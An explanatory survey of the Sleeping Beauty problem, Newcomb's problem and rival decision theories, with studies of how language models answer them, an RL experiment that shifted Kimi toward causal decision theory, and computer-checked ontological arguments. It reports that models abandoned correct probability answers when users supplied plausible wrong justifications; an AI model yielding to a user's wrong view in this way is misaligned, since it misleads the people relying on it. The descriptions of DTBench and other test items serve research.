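Bets might seem to offer a way of settling the question. Suppose that a ticket pays 1 if the coin landed heads, and that a bookmaker offers one to Beauty at price p every time she wakes. If the coin landed heads, she buys one ticket and gains 1 − p. If it landed tails, she buys two worthless tickets and loses 2p. Her average gain per experiment is

½ × (1 − p) − ½ × 2p = ½ − 3p/2

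which is zero when p = 1/3. If the bookmaker sells her only one ticket per experiment, her average gain is ½ × (1 − p) − ½ × p, and the fair price is 1/2.

Halfers and thirders can agree on both calculations and on how often a guess is right. As *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) points out, if Beauty always guesses heads, she is right at about a third of her awakenings but in half of the experiments.

Thirders may cite the price at each awakening as support, because it matches their credence. Halfers can reply that the price is low because Beauty buys twice as many tickets when she loses. Someone who stayed awake all week would also pay no more than 1/3 per ticket if tails committed her to buying two, while still believing the coin was fair.

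The price Beauty is willing to pay depends on her credence and on which tickets she takes into account. She might consider only the ticket on offer, or she might reason that she will make the same decision at the other awakening, if there is one.

| Credence in heads | Highest price, counting only this ticket | Highest price, counting both tickets if tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

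A thirder who counts one ticket and a halfer who counts both will pay the same price, 1/3, and break even. A thirder who counts both is too cautious, and a halfer who counts one will lose money on average. We therefore cannot infer the right credence from bets until we know which tickets Beauty should count, and theories of rational choice differ on that.

Bets create a problem for Lewis's version of the halfer view. On Sunday, Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2, so she should be willing to sell a bookmaker a ticket that pays 1 if the coin lands heads for 1/2. On Monday he tells her the day, her credence rises to 2/3, and she should be willing to buy the ticket back for 2/3. She then loses 1/6 however the coin lands. Thirders and double halfers avoid this loss because their credence is 1/2 both on Sunday and after they learn that it is Monday. A follower of Lewis can still reject the assumption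 that credences should fix betting prices, as some critics of the Dutch Book argument do.

### Different models of the same story

Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues concluded in 2016 that the conflicting answers come from different modelling assumptions. In their model, Beauty learns on waking that she has this exact experience on Monday or Tuesday. That claim describes the course of the experiment without referring to today, so she can conditionalize her Sunday credences on it in the ordinary way. The result depends on how likely she is to have the same experience on both days.

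A simplified example shows why. Suppose that the researchers show Beauty a number from 1 to 6 whenever they wake her, and that she sees a 4. If the coin landed heads, the probability that she sees a 4 at some point in the experiment is 1/6. If it landed tails, the probability depends on how the researchers choose the numbers:

- If they show the same random number on both days, the probability is also 1/6. Seeing a 4 is no evidence about the coin, and her credence in heads stays at 1/2.
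- If they always show two different numbers, the probability is 2/6. A 4 is twice as likely after tails, and her credence falls to 1/3.
- If they roll a die separately each day, the probability is 11/36. Her credence falls to 6/17, or about 0.35.

If the experiences are independent and there are far more than six possibilities, the answer approaches 1/3. So in this model, halfers are right if the two awakenings would be exactly alike, and thirders are right if some detail, however trivial, would always differ.

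Ackermans thinks a model of this kind is too weak because it cannot express the self-locating part of Beauty's evidence, that she is awake *today*. *Revisiting the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2024) also defends 1/3, but for a different reason. It sets out probability models for both answers and argues that the halfer model gives the right credences for the experimenters, while Beauty needs the thirder model because the drug has erased her memory and she does not know the day. It adds that reaching 1/3 does not require the notion of self-locating belief, so its account differs from Ackermans's on what a model of the story has to contain.

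### How language models answer

In an informal survey in early 2026, all seven language models gave the thirder answer. Four were American (ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4) and three were Chinese (Kimi K2.5, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2). One prompt asked for each model's "personal" answers to the Sleeping Beauty problem and to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. Another asked for its confidence in each answer as a percentage. The models tended to report higher confidence for Sleeping Beauty than for Newcomb's problem.

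The survey's author called it an exploration and listed several weaknesses. Slight changes to the wording of the prompts noticeably changed the confidence figures, and the word "personal" may have influenced the answers. Two of the models ran in the author's own accounts, which may have stored preferences, though repeating the questions anonymously gave about the same results. Apart from such informal repeats, the survey seems to have used one conversation per model, while the author thought a proper study would need thousands of runs.

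The agreement between the seven models is striking, but they were trained on much of the same text, so their answers are not independent evidence. If most writing about the problem favours 1/3, all seven could have learned the answer from it. The author also considered that human raters may have rewarded the answer during training, and that the models may agree because 1/3 is correct.

The prompt named the problem without describing it, so a model had to remember a famous text to answer at all. The survey cannot show whether the model then worked out the answer or remembered that too.

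Claude's answer was less stable than the agreement suggests. After reading a series of posts defending double halfing and being led through the reasoning, it sometimes adopted that view with 55 per cent confidence. A good argument might have this effect on a careful philosopher, but bad arguments can also change models' answers. In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) added wrong answers to probability problems as the user's opinion. When the wrong answer came with a plausible justification written by another model, accuracy fell by an average of 34 per cent relative to its original level.

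Ordinary people answer differently from the models. In *Sleeping Beauty Goes to the Lab*, Colombo, Lai and Crupi (2019) gave participants several versions of the problem with different information available. The pattern of their judgments matched neither the halfer nor the thirder view. People tended to treat self-locating information as relevant, as thirders do, but gave it much less weight. They answered on a seven-point scale, so their answers can't be read as exact credences between 1/3 and 1/2. The comparison with the models is also loose, because the participants judged versions of the story while the models responded to its name. Still, the models' confident and unanimous answer of 1/3 looks more like the leading view in the philosophical literature than an untrained reaction to the story.

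### Telling reasoning from recall

Memory can both help and mislead a model on other famous puzzles. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models on genuine riddles and on altered versions that resemble them but need a different answer. All nine did worse on the altered versions. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered one. The problem is much less severe in some models than in others. Accuracy over all the questions ranged from 58.5 per cent for DeepSeek V3.1 to 91 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also had the smallest drop on the altered versions.

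Avena and colleagues found something similar in probability. They tested eight models, each with and without written reasoning, on 50 standard textbook exercises and 20 problems designed to mislead intuition. Average accuracy was 96 per cent on the standard exercises and 59 per cent on the misleading ones. The best model on the misleading problems, ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, reached 84 per cent. The models were nearly perfect on most well-known paradoxes in their usual wording, but when the researchers disguised the stories, accuracy fell by more than 20 per cent on average. That drop may understate how much the models relied on memory, because some of the stronger ones recognized the original puzzle through the disguise.

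One of the disguised problems reverses the answer to the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a car is behind one of three doors, and a contestant picks a door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Switching wins the car two times out of three.

In the altered version, the contestant wants the golden sheep, which the host cannot tell from the ordinary one. The host picks at random from the other doors that hide a sheep, and the door he opens reveals the ordinary sheep. If the contestant first picked the golden sheep, he had to reveal the ordinary one. If she first picked the car, he had a 1/2 chance of revealing it, since he could have opened either door. She is therefore twice as likely to have picked the golden sheep as the car, so she should stay. Several models answered "switch", which is the correct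 answer to the original problem.

Answer keys for such problems can also rest on disputable assumptions. *Counterintuitive Problems in Discrete Probability* (Avena et al., 2026) contains the 20 misleading problems and their solutions. In one of them, a thief takes two plants at random from 51 petunias and 50 orchids, and Bob sees that one of the two is a petunia. The key gives 1/2 as the probability that both are petunias. That is correct if Bob saw one particular plant, because 50 of the remaining 100 are petunias. If he learned only that at least one of the two was a petunia, the answer is 1/3, because there are 1,275 pairs of petunias and 2,550 mixed pairs. The probability depends on exactly what Bob learned and how, as it does for Beauty when she wakes, so a model that answers 1/3 may have reasoned well from a different reading.

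A simpler check on recall is to reword a question without changing its answer. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) did this with 100 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It tested six models on each question in its original form, in a paraphrase and in a form that referred to its subject indirectly. Accuracy fell most on the indirect questions about law and ethics, two subjects whose original questions were especially common online. With only about 17 questions per subject, the ranking of subjects is uncertain.

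A brief search turned up no study that applied any of these methods to the Sleeping Beauty problem, though one may exist. The problem is not among the 20 that Avena and colleagues used. Such a test would be easy to build, because small changes to the numbers lead to different answers on both views:

| Version | Thirder's credence in heads | Halfer's credence in heads |
|---|---|---|
| Original: heads, one awakening; tails, two | 1/3 | 1/2 |
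| Heads, two awakenings; tails, one | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Heads, two awakenings; tails, three | 2/5 | 1/2 |
| As the original, but the coin lands heads with probability 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

A model that has memorized only "the answer is 1/3" would be wrong in the last three rows, whether halfers or thirders are right. The last row is particularly useful because the thirder's answer is 1/2, a number that a model relying on memory would associate with halfers. A model could still have memorized the general formula, so a thorough test would also disguise the story, for instance by making it about a night guard who forgets each shift.

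Questions about money would measure skill without assuming that halfers or thirders are right. A test could state how often the bookmaker offers a ticket and ask what price breaks even on average per experiment. For a ticket offered at every awakening, the answer is 1/3 in the original version and 2/5 when heads brings two awakenings and tails three. Halfers and thirders accept both answers. If a model answered such questions correctly but gave its own credence as 1/3 in every version, that would suggest it could do the calculation and had simply recalled its opinion.

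Researchers could also ask a model, in separate chats, for Beauty's credence that it is Monday, her credence in heads once she learns that it is Monday, and her credence in heads on waking. In the original version, heads is possible only on Monday, so the first number times the second should equal the third. The thirder's credences pass this check (2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3), and so do Lewis's (3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2). The usual double halfer's credences fail it (3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, not 1/2), because she rejects the form of conditionalization that the check assumes. A failing model's answers could therefore reflect a reasoned position or a simple inconsistency, and researchers would need a further question to tell which.

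## Decision theory and Newcomb-like problems

The fair price of Beauty's ticket depended on whether she should count only the ticket on offer or also the one she would buy at the other awakening. Her decision today does not cause the other decision, but it is strong evidence of what she decides then. The two leading theories of rational choice differ on whether such evidence matters. According to causal decision theory (CDT), one should choose the act with the best expected effects, so Beauty should count one ticket. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), one should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome, so she should count both.

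### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers usually compare the two theories on a puzzle named after the physicist William Newcomb. Robert Nozick introduced it in print in 1969. A participant finds two boxes. The clear box contains $1,000, and the opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"), and she keeps whatever is inside. Before she came in, a predictor examined her and predicted her choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he predicted that she would take only that box, and left it empty if he predicted that she would take both. She knows all this, and that he is right 90 per cent of the time, but she doesn't know what he predicted.

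In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) spells out conditions that most versions of Newcomb's problem leave unstated. Nobody can change the contents of the boxes after the prediction. The participant has plenty of time to think and may change her mind. She plays only once and cares only about the money.

"Right 90 per cent of the time" is also too vague a description of the predictor. Suppose that 90 of every 100 participants take both boxes and the predictor predicts "both" for everyone. He is right 90 per cent of the time, but the opaque box is always empty, so even EDT recommends taking both. Neal therefore requires the predictor to be equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take two.

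### What each theory recommends

EDT evaluates each choice by what the participant should expect if she learns that she has made it. The predictor has probably foreseen her choice, so she should expect him to have filled the box if she one-boxes and left it empty if she two-boxes.

- One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Two boxes: 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000

So EDT recommends one-boxing, and would do so for any predictor who is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. The size of the prize matters more than the predictor's accuracy. If the prize in the opaque box were $1,001 instead of a million, EDT would recommend one-boxing only if he were right more than about 99.95 per cent of the time.

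Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent judges each choice by what it would cause. Her choice can't change whether the million is already in the box. Let q be her credence that the box is full.

- One box: q × $1,000,000
- Two boxes: q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever q is, so CDT recommends two-boxing.

Both theories calculate expected utility, but with different probabilities. EDT uses the probability that the box is full given her choice, which is 0.9 if she one-boxes and 0.1 if she two-boxes. CDT uses the same probability, q, for both choices.

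We can check what causal decision theory recommends by doing the calculation, and a defender of evidential decision theory will get the same result as a defender of causal decision theory. But calculation can't settle which theory is right, because it doesn't show which probability a rational person should use.

What a decision theory recommends can be checked, but it is not always easy to work out. Neal argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, she cannot tell whether she is the real participant or the simulation, and in the simulation her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Suppose she has a credence of 1/2 that she is the simulation, and wants the real participant to get the money. One-boxing gains $1,000,000 if she is the simulation and loses $1,000 if she is not, for an average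 gain of $499,500. Neal points out that causal decision theory then recommends one-boxing, although he thinks two-boxing is right with any predictor we could build today.

### The case for two boxes and the case for one

Two-boxers can appeal to a friend of the chooser who sees into the opaque box. Whether the box is full or empty, he hopes she takes both. She knows this without hearing from him, and it seems foolish to ignore advice that a better-informed friend would give either way.

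One-boxers reply that this kind of reasoning can go wrong. A student might think that she will pass her exam or fail it, and that either way she would rather have had the evening off, so she shouldn't revise. Her mistake is to ignore that she is more likely to pass if she revises. Similarly, the participant is more likely to find a million if she one-boxes. Two-boxers answer that revising helps to *cause* a pass, while one-boxing doesn't help to cause the million. Both sides agree about the facts of the two cases but disagree about whether a non-causal connection should count in deciding what to do.

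The best-known argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up richer. They take home $900,000 on average, about nine times as much as two-boxers. If the aim is to get money, it is strange to call the poorer group the rational one.

Defenders of two-boxing reply that this comparison is unfair because the groups faced different boxes. Two-boxers got $1,000 more than one-boxers both when the opaque box was full ($1,001,000 versus $1,000,000) and when it was empty ($1,000 versus nothing). Their average is lower only because the predictor usually left their opaque box empty.

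The predictor leaves the opaque box empty for two-boxers because he can tell that they will take both boxes. Causal decision theory (CDT) itself recommends becoming a one-boxer *before* the prediction, since that would influence what the predictor does. A follower of CDT would therefore pay for a pill that guaranteed she would one-box, yet without the pill she would take both boxes an hour later, after the prediction. Critics find this absurd. Defenders say that she faces two decisions with different effects, so it is unsurprising that CDT recommends different choices.

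EDT has its own awkward case. Suppose a gene causes heart attacks and also makes people sleep late, but sleeping late is itself harmless. Sleeping late is evidence of having the gene, so EDT seems to recommend getting up early, even though this does nothing to prevent a heart attack.

Defenders of EDT reply with the "tickle defence". The gene presumably works by making people want to sleep late. Someone who notices this desire already has evidence that she carries the gene, and acting on the desire gives her no further evidence, so EDT permits her to sleep late. This reply does not apply to Newcomb's problem as Neal states it, because he stipulates that nothing the participant knows about herself, including an inclination towards one box, affects how likely the prediction is to match her choice.

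Neal hopes to settle the matter by describing predictors that could exist and that rely on ordinary statistical patterns, such as those in people's ages and school grades. He expects everyone to agree that one should take both boxes in such cases. That would be a real advance, but he acknowledges that 57 years of debate have not produced a consensus.

### DTBench

Neal quotes the philosopher Arif Ahmed's view that no real person has ever faced or will ever face Newcomb's problem. Similar situations are easy to arrange for language models. Anyone with access to a model can predict its answer by running it on the same prompt, and two copies of a model can negotiate or play a game with each other.

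The Decision Theory Benchmark (DTBench) tests how well models reason about Newcomb-like problems. According to Epoch AI, it has 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions, most of them original and written by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld. Of these, 407 are *capability questions*, with answers that experts of all camps should accept, such as what causal decision theory recommends in a given case. The other 130 are *attitude questions*, on which informed experts disagree, such as whether to one-box in Newcomb's problem. The benchmark records a model's attitudes but does not score them as right or wrong.

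*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a study of whether models cooperate with similar models, includes sample questions from a Newcomb-like set with the same division. One capability question is whether Alice, who is about to face a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, should buy and wear a sleep mask.

Whether Alice should buy the mask depends on how she makes decisions. If she follows EDT, she should buy it. Without the mask, she will see whether the million is there, so her choice can't give her any further evidence about it, and she will take both boxes. A good predictor will foresee this and leave the large box empty. With the mask on, she can't see the contents, so taking only the large box is evidence that it holds the million. She will take only that box, and the predictor will foresee this and fill it. If she follows CDT, she will take both boxes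 with or without the mask, so buying it would waste money. Working this out doesn't require deciding between the theories, but it does take several steps.

The division is less clear in another sample question, which describes a gene that causes both heart attacks and late waking, then asks whether waking up late causes heart attacks. The study lists this as an attitude question, although the description supports the answer "no" in the ordinary sense of "cause".

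Random guessing would score 40 per cent on DTBench's capability questions, so a model that knew half the answers and guessed the rest would score about 70. In August 2026 Cooper and colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5 answered 98 per cent correctly, which leaves about eight errors. These could in principle be mistakes in the answer key, but a second expert, Emery Cooper, independently checked every answer, and DTBench's developers believe that a perfect reasoner would score at or close to 100. One expert's agreement doesn't show that every camp in decision theory would agree, but it is good evidence for questions whose answers follow from definitions.

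### Which theory models favour

*Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, by the blogger jacktlab, reports an informal 2025 test in which nine language models were asked, "Would you one-box or two-box in Newcomb's problem?" All nine chose one box, although Mistral Small first declined to express a preference and answered only when pressed. The seven models in *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, an informal survey about Sleeping Beauty, also one-boxed.

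Two-boxing is more popular among academic philosophers, so the models aren't simply copying them. But one-boxing is much more popular on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality, and the models' training data probably includes its many posts on the subject. jacktlab pointed out that the test used only one wording. In a few pilot trials, models seemed less willing to cooperate with a copy of themselves than to one-box, even though the two problems have much the same structure. If that result holds up, the models may have learned an answer to a famous puzzle rather than a general way of making decisions.

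A University of Latvia thesis, *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās* (roughly, "The decision-theoretic behaviour of large language models in Newcomb-type problems"), put 64 problems to 15 models six times each, collecting 5,760 responses. A program varied the type of problem, the subject matter and the payoffs. On average, the models supported evidential decision theory (EDT) 84 per cent of the time.

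The thesis also tested capability, and the models answered 93.8 per cent of the questions about EDT correctly but only 48.7 per cent of those about CDT. This makes the 84 per cent harder to interpret, because a model that can't work out what CDT recommends can't make an informed judgment against it. The low score might instead reflect bias, if models asked what CDT recommends tended to give the answer they favoured themselves. In either case, support for EDT would be weak evidence of a considered opinion.

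The thesis describes its results as initial. Its 5,760 responses amount to far fewer independent opinions, since they come from 15 models and variations on a limited number of themes. The weakness on CDT also cannot be nearly as large in the best current models. Claude Fable 5 made only about eight errors on all of DTBench, so at most about eight were on questions about CDT.

Newer models often favour neither CDT nor EDT when they can choose freely. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named *functional decision theory* (FDT) as the correct theory in 100 out of 100 attempts. According to FDT, one should choose as if deciding what one's decision procedure does everywhere it operates, including inside an accurate prediction. FDT and EDT agree about Newcomb's problem but differ in other cases. Suppose a driver will rescue a woman stranded in the desert only if he predicts that she will pay him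 once they reach town. Once she is in town, both CDT and EDT recommend that she keep her money, because paying can't cause her rescue or give her new evidence that it happened. FDT recommends that she pay, because people who would pay are the ones who get rescued.

DTBench classifies attitudes only by their agreement with EDT and CDT, so a follower of FDT will usually look like a follower of EDT. Some attitude questions also depend on matters other than decision theory. One example, from Cooper, the expert who checked the answer key, asks whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer after noticing that a program will make an AI agent behave more in line with CDT than with EDT. Claude Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times. DTBench counts this as the CDT answer, but someone who rejects CDT could easily say "no" too. Of the 33 questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT, Cooper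 regarded 16 as confounded in this way.

### Training Kimi to defect

A 2026 research note, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, tested whether training could change a model's view without teaching it any philosophy. "RL" stands for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely in future. The model was Kimi K2.6, and the task was the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, a game against a copy of oneself. Each copy chooses separately whether to cooperate or defect, and a copy receives these points:

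| | The other copy cooperates | The other copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| It cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| It defects | 2 | 0 |

The structure closely resembles Newcomb's problem. CDT recommends defecting because it gains a point whatever the other copy does, just as taking the clear box adds money whatever the opaque box contains. The other copy's cooperation is worth two points and corresponds to finding the opaque box full.

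EDT's recommendation depends on how likely the copies are to choose alike. If that probability is m whether a copy cooperates or defects, the expected score is m − (1 − m) = 2m − 1 for cooperating and 2 × (1 − m) for defecting, so cooperating has the higher expected score only if m is above 3/4.

Being copies doesn't guarantee this, because language models choose their words partly at random. Suppose that both copies cooperate with the same probability, but that a copy thinks every value of this probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Given its own choice, it should then think the other copy only 2/3 likely to choose the same, so EDT recommends defecting. EDT recommends cooperating if the copy is confident that the shared probability is close to either 0 or 1, without knowing which.

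The researchers wrote 32 versions of the game without using terms such as "prisoner" or "decision theory". In one, two market stalls hold their prices or cut them. In another, each copy writes a haiku, and the score depends on whether the poems mention a river. Some versions gave 10 points instead of 2 for defecting against a cooperator, so EDT recommends cooperating only when m is above 11/12 rather than 3/4.

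Kimi attempted each game 16 times per round of training, and each attempt received its average score against the other 15. Suppose 12 attempts cooperate and 4 defect, with the payoffs in the table. A cooperating attempt meets 11 cooperators and 4 defectors and averages (11 − 4) / 15, or about 0.47. A defecting attempt meets 12 cooperators and 3 defectors and averages 24 / 15 = 1.6. The group average is 0.75.

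Training strengthens whichever choice scores above the group's average. In any group that mixes cooperators and defectors, that choice is defection, even though a group of all cooperators scores 1 and a group of all defectors scores 0. The calculation treats the other copies' choices as fixed, much as causal decision theory (CDT) does. The note cites a 2021 proof by Bell and colleagues that a broad class of learning systems can settle only on CDT-like behaviour in problems of this kind.

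Kimi therefore predictably learned to defect. More surprisingly, when asked "What do you think is the correct decision theory?" in 1,000 attempts, the trained model was 3.4 times as likely as the original to answer CDT. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. Only 3 of those 24 questions were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies, while 7 involved a predictor and 3 were abstract questions about the theories.

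Kimi's new opinion was not very stable. When asked whether it is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma, the original model never answered yes in 20 attempts, while the trained model did so in 18 of 20. But when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, the trained model never answered yes. Its written reasoning suggests that the mention of LessWrong led it to reason its way to the view that cooperation is rational.

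The experiment used one model and games designed to produce the effect easily. Companies are unlikely to train their models on anything so direct, and they may reward a team of copies for its joint score, which would favour cooperation. The note does not estimate how large the effect would be in ordinary training.

### Whether a model's view is evidence about the theories

We usually treat a skilled reasoner's opinion as some evidence that it is true. This makes sense to the extent that she would have been less likely to hold the opinion if it were false. A chess master's view of a position is worth having because a master who was often wrong would have lost games.

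Kimi's training provided no such connection. The researchers' scoring rewarded defection and would have done so whichever theory is right, so the trained Kimi's preference for CDT is not evidence for CDT. The experiment doesn't support the original Kimi's preference for other theories either, since that may equally be a result of the texts it learned from.

Skill on the capability questions doesn't solve this problem, because a model's opinion about which theory is right can change considerably while its ability to apply both theories stays almost the same. After training, Kimi still answered just under 90 per cent of the capability questions correctly, and any decline was too small to distinguish easily from chance.

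The note also reports that stronger models have so far favoured CDT less. This would be some evidence for one-boxing if we knew that better reasoning had produced the change, but later models also differ from earlier ones in their training data and in the behaviour their developers rewarded. Agreement between models adds little evidence here, as with Sleeping Beauty, because they learned from much of the same text.

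These doubts apply less to a model's arguments than to its verdicts. If a model found a new objection to the tickle defence, philosophers could assess the objection without knowing how the model came to prefer one theory.

A commenter on the note suggested telling the trained Kimi how it had acquired its preference for CDT, to see whether it would abandon that preference. A philosopher who learned that a pill had made her a two-boxer would have reason to go through the arguments again. If Kimi abandoned CDT when told, it might be reconsidering the arguments too, or it might be giving the answer that seemed expected. To test this, researchers could falsely tell the original Kimi that training had given it its preference for other theories, and see whether it abandoned that preference as readily.

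## Translating philosophical arguments into formal logic

Philosophers can assess a model's argument without trusting its verdict, for example by translating the argument into a formal language and having a proof assistant check it. Language models can now do some of the translating. *Autoformalization* is the automatic translation of natural-language statements or arguments into a formal language. In *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues also require the formula to mean the same as the original by some stated standard. They distinguish this standard from the tests for whether a translation meets it, which only approximate sameness of meaning.

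The puzzles that models pass to solvers state all their premises. A philosophical argument usually needs more preparation.

### From a paragraph to a proof

Take an old argument against free will: "Necessarily, what God foreknows happens; God foreknows that I will act; so I necessarily act."

The translator first finds the premises and the conclusion. Here "so" marks the conclusion, but in a longer text the translator has to separate the premises from illustrations and from views the author is only reporting. The translator then adds any premises the author relied on but didn't state. If this argument continued "so I am not free", it would need the further premise that nobody acts freely if they act necessarily.

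Let K stand for "God foreknows that I will act", A for "I act", and □ for "necessarily". In modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, □A is true if A is true in every possible world (every way things could have been). Representing "God foreknows that I will act" with a single letter leaves out the sentence's inner structure, so only the first premise connects K with A. That is enough for this argument, but not for an argument about everything God knows.

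This argument can be translated in two ways, because "necessarily" can apply to the whole conditional "if God foreknows it, it happens" or only to its second half. Medieval philosophers called the first reading the necessity of the consequence and the second the necessity of the consequent.

| Version | Premises | Does □A follow? | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity governs the whole conditional | □(if K then A); K | no | the inference |
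| Necessity governs only the consequent | if K then □A; K | yes | the first premise |
| Revised: the foreknowledge is itself necessary | □(if K then A); □K | yes | the second premise |

A model finder is a program that looks for small situations where an argument's premises are true and its conclusion is false. It can show that the first version is invalid with only two possible worlds. In the actual world, God foreknows that I will act, and I do. In the other, I don't act, and God doesn't foreknow that I will. "If K then A" holds in both worlds, so both premises are true. But I don't act in the second world, so □A is false.

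A proof assistant accepts the second version because it is an instance of modus ponens. But the first premise now means that if God foreknows my act, I could not have done otherwise, which people who believe in both foreknowledge and free will reject.

The proof assistant confirms that the second version is valid, but it doesn't show whether the author meant it. The word order suggests the first reading, although the conclusion makes sense only on the second. Philosophers often charitably choose the reading that makes an argument valid, but doing so here would attribute to the author a premise she may never have accepted. The argument probably sounds convincing because people accept the premise on one reading and draw the conclusion on the other.

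The last step is to revise the argument. A defender might say that God's foreknowledge lies in the past and nobody can change the past, which gives the third version. This version is valid, since if K and "if K then A" hold in every world, so does A. But □ has to mean the same thing throughout. In the first premise, □ is naturally read as logical necessity, because nobody can know something false. God's knowledge of my act is not logically necessary, since I might never have been born. If □ instead means "nobody can now prevent it", the dispute is about whether past knowledge of a *future* act is as fixed as other past facts. A prover accepts the proof on either reading, because it checks only the proof's form and not what □ means.

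### What provers found in ontological arguments

Philosophers used provers well before language models could help. *Computer Verification for Historians of Philosophy* lists work on metaphysics by Fitelson and Zalta in 2007, on the surprise examination paradox by Novak in 2015, and on the theory of parts and wholes by Blumson in 2021. The best-known results concern ontological arguments, which try to prove God's existence from definitions and general principles, without appeal to experience.

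In the eleventh century, Anselm defined God as that than which nothing greater can be conceived. Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta published a valid version of his argument for God's existence in 1991, and in 2011 they reported that the program Prover9 had found a shorter one. The shorter version uses only one of their three premises, which is that if God, so defined, does not exist, then something greater than God can be conceived.

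The proof is by contradiction. If the thing did not exist, something greater than it would be conceivable. But by definition nothing greater is conceivable, so it must exist.

The remaining premise is about "the conceivable thing than which nothing greater can be conceived", and there may be no such thing. One of the two discarded premises was that there is one, at least among conceivable things, and the other helped to show that there is only one. Prover9 could do without them because, in Oppenheimer and Zalta's logic, a simple statement about "the so-and-so" is false unless exactly one thing fits the description. The remaining premise therefore already implies that exactly one thing fits, so someone who doubted the discarded premises should doubt this one too. The shorter argument is no easier to believe, but the disagreement is now about a single premise.

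Kurt Gödel left a more elaborate argument in notes from 1970, and Dana Scott produced a slightly different version. The basic notion is that of a *positive* property, roughly one that a perfect being should have. Scott's version has five axioms:

- Of any property and its negation, exactly one is positive.
- Any property that a positive property necessarily entails is positive.
- Being Godlike, which means having every positive property, is positive.
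- A positive property is necessarily positive.
- Necessary existence is positive.

An *essence* of a thing is a property it has that necessarily entails all its other properties. A thing has *necessary existence* if each of its essences has an instance in every possible world. The conclusion is that, necessarily, there is a Godlike being.

Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo formalized Gödel's ontological argument and checked it by computer in *Formalization, Mechanization and Automation of Gödel's Proof of God's Existence* (2013). Using theorem provers, they confirmed that the conclusion follows from Scott's axioms and found that Gödel's own axioms are inconsistent.

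Gödel's definition of an essence doesn't require a thing to have the property that is its essence. An impossible property, such as being different from oneself, is therefore an essence of everything, because a property that nothing could have trivially entails every other. For a thing to exist necessarily, this impossible property would need an instance in every world, so nothing could exist necessarily. This contradicts Gödel's axioms, because necessary existence is positive and the first two axioms imply that every positive property could have an instance. (If one could not, it would trivially entail its own negation, and both would be positive.) The notes had been in print since 1987, but readers missed the contradiction until a prover found it.

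Scott's version is consistent, but it has another odd consequence, which Howard Sobel had discovered by hand. Suppose it is raining. A Godlike being then has the property of being such that it is raining. In Scott's version, Godlikeness is an essence of any Godlike being, so it necessarily entails all of that being's properties, including this one. A Godlike being exists in every possible world, so it is raining in every possible world. The same reasoning works for any truth, so every truth is necessary. Philosophers call this *modal collapse*. As *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (2019) reports, provers quickly confirmed it, and the premises can be true only if there is exactly one possible world.

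So if I act, I necessarily act, whether or not anyone foreknows it. Spinoza, who held that nothing could have been otherwise, might have welcomed this result, but most philosophers would give up an axiom to avoid it.

### Two projects from 2026

*Demodalising Gödel's God?* (Benzmüller 2026) also examines modal collapse, using a formalization that a language model helped to write. Odifreddi and Gomes had argued that collapse is built into any argument of Gödel's type. In such arguments, the positive properties form an *ultrafilter*: for each property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both, and whatever follows from positive properties is also positive. God is the individual who has exactly the positive properties. Benzmüller shows that these conditions do not produce the collapse.

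His counterexample has two possible worlds and one individual, who exists in both. A property is positive in a world exactly when the individual has it there. The individual therefore has every positive property in each world, so a Godlike being exists necessarily. But something can still be true in only one world. If it rains only in the second, then rain is true there but not necessary, so there is no modal collapse.

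This model violates Gödel's fourth axiom, because "being such that it is raining" is positive in the second world but not in the first. Benzmüller proves that the fourth axiom is equivalent to modal collapse given the ultrafilter conditions, so Gödel's own system still collapses. Whether the fourth axiom belongs to the ultrafilter structure is still in dispute, and that question can't be settled with Isabelle, the proof assistant he used.

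A model finder found the counterexample. Benzmüller then wrote it out and proved its properties in Isabelle, so that the result would not depend on the model finder. He declares that Anthropic's Claude supported the work, especially the formalization, and that he reviewed and verified every formal claim. The declaration does not specify how much of the formalization Claude wrote or how often he had to correct it.

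*Bennett's Conjecture in Lean 4* (Nakamura, 2026) formalizes the first part of Spinoza's *Ethics*. In Proposition V, Spinoza claims that no two substances share an attribute, such as thought or spatial extension. Jonathan Bennett objected in 1984 that Spinoza's proof shows at most that two substances cannot share *all* their attributes. Michael Della Rocca replied in 2008 that the proof works if one adds Spinoza's principle that everything has a sufficient reason. If two substances are distinct, something must make them so, and only a difference in attributes could.

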